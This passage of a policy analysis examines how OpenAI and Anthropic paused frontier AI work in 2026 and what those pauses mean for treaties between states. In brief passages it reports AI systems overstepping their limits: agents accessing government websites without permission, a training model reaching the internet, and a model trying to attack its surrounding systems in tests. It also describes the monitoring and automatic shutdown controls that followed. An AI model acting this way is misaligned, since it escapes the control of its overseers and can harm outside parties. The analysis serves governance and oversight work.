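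Later that month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

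On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In a separate expert-led assessment, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model two days after confirming the level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

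OpenAI did much of its preparation after the warning. Before the summer, it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all such reinforcement learning runs and tests of its more capable models, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity being monitored. It also had to move research jobs to more isolated systems, which caused "great cost and delays". The company had written that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Nearly sixteen months later, on 18 August, it still described that update as a future step.

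The new safeguards improved on the old ones. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI also deliberately gave the models chances to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. The predecessor, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

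Only 27 days passed between the announcement that Astra might be Critical and its release, but OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, had begun tightening security after the July attack, and owned the systems it needed to change. A government starting an inspectorate would have none of those advantages, so this case doesn't show that preparation can wait for the trigger.

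### A trigger or a decision at the time

| What the company paused | Immediate cause | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code-running research jobs, July | Attack on Hugging Face | Not on OpenAI's own assessment |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for two weeks, by August | Mainly the same attack | Probably not |
| Astra work without stricter security, from 7 August | Tests that could not rule out the Critical level | Largely |
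| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | No |
| Anthropic's general release of new advanced models, 30 November | A decision to let safeguards catch up | No |

The two-week pause is the hardest to classify. On 18 August OpenAI linked the slowdown to both the July attack and the finding about Astra, but on 1 September it wrote only that the pause followed the attack. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the pause began by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

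OpenAI paused in September after agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission, and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had not announced in advance what would trigger such a pause or what evidence would end one. The same month, the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a version that had become more persistent at completing tasks, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of each major reinforcement learning run before continuing it, but the company was still working out the rules.

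By November OpenAI had turned some of these decisions into standing procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training now ran without live internet access, that staff had to review a model before it moved from research to internal use and again before release, and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This trigger is unusually clear-cut because no committee has to approve the stop, but OpenAI adopted it only after a model in training had already reached the internet.

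Anthropic's pause came after it reached a threshold, but its policy did not connect the two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that on 10 November the company told investors it had met its AI research threshold, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected of future models. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy allows the company to count expected progress as well as observed progress.

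Twenty days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In August it had said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's measures as voluntary steps towards laws he wants. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

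In 2026, companies paused mostly in response to events that had just happened. Only one pause was largely because a model had approached a written threshold. The pauses are reassuring evidence that companies are willing to do more than they promised. They are less useful to a competitor deciding whether to hold back too, because it needs to know in advance what the other company will do and for how long.

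### Laws that build on the frameworks

These commitments began as voluntary, but governments now require large developers to adopt similar ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, the duties to assess and reduce risk include adopting such a framework.

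The laws leave companies considerable freedom over what they promise. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the month after California's law took effect. Both companies also keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says its legal framework applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI says the legal framework covers released models and, in some cases, internally used models that might get around human oversight. A decision to pause training an unreleased model could easily fall outside it.

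Still, companies that must report incidents to a regulator can no longer choose to keep them private. This makes the information used to judge whether a trigger has been met more reliable, even where the law does not set the trigger.

### What carries over to states

Anthropic's early hiring is the most encouraging precedent for preparing in advance, but it depended on the company's wish to release its next model. A treaty could try to create a similar motive by requiring a sceptical state to complete its preparation before it receives something it wants, such as access to advanced chips. The state would then have a reason to train inspectors even if it expected that they would never carry out an inspection.

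Governments could also copy Anthropic's practice of publishing preparation goals with dates. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of its deadline of 1 January 2027. Two states that disagree about the danger could still agree that one of them will have 50 trained inspectors by a certain date, and could count them. But Anthropic can change its goals and grades its own progress, so states would need stricter terms.

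The rule of acting when tests cannot rule out a danger would be harder to transfer to an agreement between states. A company that already believes in the danger accepts the false alarms this rule produces, but a sceptical state would bargain hard to avoid them.

A treaty should be harder to revise than a company's commitments. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, whereas a state usually needs the other parties' consent to amend a treaty. A state can withdraw, but the other parties will know that it has.

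States that fear a rival will go ahead are in a worse position than companies with the same fear. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competing companies, although agreement looked difficult. The following month, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to change developers' incentives and help them coordinate. A government can do that by making all companies follow the same rule. The United States and China have no higher authority to ask, so each would have to rely on what it could verify about the other and on what it could withhold if the other broke its promise.
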